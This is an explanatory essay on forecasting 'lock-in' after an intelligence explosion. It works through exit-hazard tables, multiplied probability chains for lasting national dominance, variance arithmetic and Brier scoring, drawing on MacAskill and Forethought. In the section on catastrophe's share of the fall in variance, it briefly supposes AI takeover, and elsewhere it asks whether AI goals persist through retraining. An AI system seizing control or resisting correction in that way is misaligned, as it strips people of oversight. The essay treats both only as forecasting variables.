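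A forecaster may therefore need to use a high hazard during the upheaval and a low one afterwards. The table compares a regime whose hazard falls in this way with one whose hazard is constant.

| Exit hazard | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% a year for ten years, then 0.01% | 35% | 32% |

The two regimes have almost the same chance of lasting a century, but very different chances of lasting a millennium. If AI both speeds up history and later stabilises it, estimates based on past regimes could be about right for the next hundred years and very wrong after that.

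MacAskill tells 80,000 Hours that he used to trust long-run trends more and thought it very unlikely that we live at a crucial time, partly because technology had advanced at a steady rate for a century. He changed his mind after seeing that people who reasoned from the underlying mechanism did better at forecasting the spread of the coronavirus, the arrival of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. He says he wishes he had tested this more formally, and that many superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) do not share his present views.

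MacAskill's examples are good evidence that such reasoning works for fast-moving technologies and diseases over a few years, which supports his views about feedback. But none of the examples concerns how long a government or a set of values lasts, and nobody has a record of successful forecasts over centuries. So a forecaster could reasonably follow MacAskill on the speed of AI progress and give more weight to history when estimating the exit hazard.

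### MacAskill's argument in numbers

To put numbers on MacAskill's argument about rivalry between countries, give each link a probability on the assumption that the earlier links have held, and multiply. Here is an illustration:

| Link | Probability, given the links above it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence explosion happens this century | 0.5 | 50% |
| One country or coalition becomes dominant as a result | 0.4 | 20% |
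| It stays dominant for 100 years | 0.3 | 6% |
| Its dominance never ends | 0.2 | 1.2% |

The result is a 6% chance of a century of dominance by this route and a 1.2% chance of permanent dominance. These products may seem surprisingly small, even if each link is fairly plausible. A 1.2% chance could still deserve attention, given how long the result would last. But calling permanent dominance more likely than not would imply a probability over forty times as high.

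MacAskill's numbers would probably be higher. In a summary for Forethought, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over 1 in 3. If it happens, he expects one country or coalition to become far more powerful than the rest. Someone closer to his view might use 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for the first three links, which gives a 28% chance of a century of dominance. A sceptic who used 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 would get 0.2%. Because the links are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the answer, so the two should start by discussing the link where their numbers differ by the largest factor. Here that is the chance that a dominant power lasts a century, which the first puts at 0.8 and the sceptic at 0.1.

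The last two links also have to be consistent with each other. A 30% chance of lasting a century corresponds to a steady hazard of about 1.2% a year, but if the hazard stays at that level, the chance of permanence is zero. The 0.2 makes sense only if the forecaster thinks the hazard might be much lower. For example, a forecaster might start with a 6% chance that the hazard is zero and a 94% chance that it is about 1.4% a year, which together give a 30% chance of lasting a century. If the power does last that long, the chance that its hazard is zero rises from 6% to 20%.

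Two mistakes are easy to make with such chains. One is to forget that each link's probability assumes the earlier links have happened. The 0.3 is the chance that a power lasts for a century after it has won an intelligence explosion, with all the tools that would give it, so an estimate based on the average lifespan of past empires may be too low. The other mistake is to add too many links. Six links at 0.7 each come to 12%, and a writer who keeps dividing the story into steps can make almost anything look improbable, especially if some steps nearly always happen together.

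**Other routes.** The 6% covers only one route. A treaty enforced by AI would be another, and the Forethought essay describes several more:

- The first people to reach other star systems might keep them indefinitely. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not, though he isn't confident, that a star system would be easier to defend than to conquer. He estimates that sending small probes to every star in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.
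- People might gain the power to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot could choose a faith that no evidence would ever shake.
- Rulers might design the next generation. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a future dictator would probably support the regime, because someone would have made them that way, and it would then have no need to watch them.

These routes lead to different kinds of lock-in. For example, the owners of a star system could keep it for ever while their values changed completely. To combine the routes' probabilities, a forecaster needs a broader feature, such as "some important part of how society works stays fixed for a century". If the other routes have a 10% chance of producing this when the dominance route does not, the total is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.10, or about 15%. The routes are not independent, because most of them depend on the same intelligence explosion.

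Before concluding that it matters who wins, a forecaster also needs to estimate the chance that the rival would have used the same power differently, with lasting effect.

### Will the variance fall by a third?

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. This estimate covers all the routes together. He gives no calculation for it, so its implications are worth working out.

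Variance measures how spread out the possibilities are, as the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the future will be worth either 100 or 0, with even odds. The mean is 50, each possibility is 50 away from it, and the variance is 50², or 2,500. A fall of a third, to about 1,667, could happen in at least two ways.

- *Everything narrows a little.* By 2100 the odds have moved from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other.
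- *Everything or nothing.* There is a one-in-three chance that this century settles the matter completely, and a two-in-three chance that it makes no difference.

The estimate is the same in both cases, but the second contains a real chance of complete lock-in, which the first rules out. A one-third reduction in variance is also smaller than it sounds, because the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the value itself, falls by only 18%.

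The two-bloc model illustrates how someone might arrive at such a number. If dominance never ends, uncertainty about which bloc rules in the very long run will fall by about 99% by 2100, because one of them will almost certainly have won by then. If dominance has a 1% chance of ending each year, knowing who rules in 2100 barely helps predict who rules in 3100. Someone who gave the permanent case a one-in-three chance would therefore estimate that uncertainty will fall by about a third.

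**The share due to catastrophe.** The same kind of arithmetic can test MacAskill's claim that most of the fall will come from things other than extinction or AI takeover. Suppose a catastrophe this century would make the future worth 0, and otherwise it will be worth 100 or 0 with even odds. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, finding out whether it happens removes about 9% of the variance. The risk would have to exceed 20% to account for more than half of a one-third fall in variance. At 50%, it would account for the whole third. His claim is therefore consistent with a fairly high risk of catastrophe, but people who expect AI to destroy everything of value have a reason to reject it.

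The estimate depends heavily on how much better the best futures are than ordinary good ones. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the idea that the best possible use of resources would produce over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use, and recommends agnosticism about it. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future worth 100,000, and that otherwise the future will be worth 100 or 0 as before. Nearly all the variance now comes from that 1%, so an event that ruled it out would remove almost all the variance while leaving 99% of possible histories unchanged. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about lock-in and still give very different answers to MacAskill's question.

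Part of the fall will also come from learning facts, such as whether AI systems can keep the same goals for decades. On average, new information reduces variance, so some fall is certain. MacAskill's argument depends on the part of the fall caused by events that could have gone the other way.

Nobody in 2100 will be able to check whether the variance fell by a third, because that would require seeing the far future, but evidence from the next few decades could change the estimate. It should go up if countries sign AI-enforced treaties with no end date, if they hand out property in space permanently, or if AI systems keep their original goals through years of retraining in a changing world. It should go down if AI systems keep drifting despite careful correction, if well-equipped dictators still fall about as often as before, or if governments attach working expiry dates to their largest decisions.

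### Common errors and how to fix them

Most errors in this field come from moving from one of the four claims to another without new evidence. Even specialists accuse each other of this. On Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill's book lumps different things together as "value lock-in". The table pairs each typical sentence with a version that someone could later mark right or wrong. The probabilities are only examples.

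| Error | Typical sentence | A version that can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Treating feedback as victory | "AI improves itself, so nobody will catch the leader." | The company with the best model on 1 January 2028 will also have the best one on 1 January 2030: 30% |
| Treating an early effect as a lasting one | "The first country to build AGI will set the course of history." | If A builds AGI first, A will have most of the world's computing power in 2100: 55%. If B does, A will have it: 35% |
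| Treating stability as dependence on history | "This system will last for centuries, so we must shape it now." | If the founding conference fails, countries will still adopt a similar system within 20 years: 70% |
| Treating persistence as irreversibility | "Nobody has repealed it in fifty years, so nobody can." | If a party that promises repeal wins the next election, the law will be gone within three years: 80% |
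| Treating a long time as for ever | "Their power is secure for a generation, and so for good." | The ruling party will lose power by 2050: 15%. By 2100: 40% |
| Changing the feature halfway | "If America wins, American values will win." | The United States will have the largest economy in 2100: 50%. If so, it will hold competitive national elections that year: 75% |
| Treating possible as probable | "AI could lock in a dictatorship." | By 2050, at least one dictator will have used AI to replace most of the country's police: 20% |

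The word "could" is especially suspect because it is correct for any event with a probability above zero, so no outcome can prove the writer wrong. To be testable, MacAskill's claim that a small lead "could soon turn into a decisive advantage" needs a size for the lead, a measure of advantage and a date. One version is that if one country's best model is at least six months ahead when AI takes over all AI research, that country will have more than 60% of the world's computing power five years later. Someone who believes the original claim might give this version a probability of 70%, while a sceptic might give it 20%.

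Once a forecast has a probability, people can score it. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Claims about path dependence are harder to score, because they compare two histories and only one will happen. If A builds AGI first, nobody will learn what would have followed if B had. Forecasters can still score their predictions for the history that happens. They can also test the same reasoning on smaller contests that happen many times, for example by predicting whether the first company to sell a new kind of product will still lead the market ten years later.

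Claims about exit hazards have the opposite problem, since they are easy to score but take too long to test. Nobody can tell an annual hazard of 1% from one of 0.1% by watching a single regime for a decade. Forecasting many features at once solves this. Suppose someone lists 200 laws, alliances, technical standards and ruling parties that experts consider locked in. If the typical hazard is 1% a year, about 19 of them should end within ten years. If it is 0.1%, only about 2 should. Ten years would be long enough to show whether the experts call things locked in too readily, though not whether an institution run by AGI would behave like those on the list.
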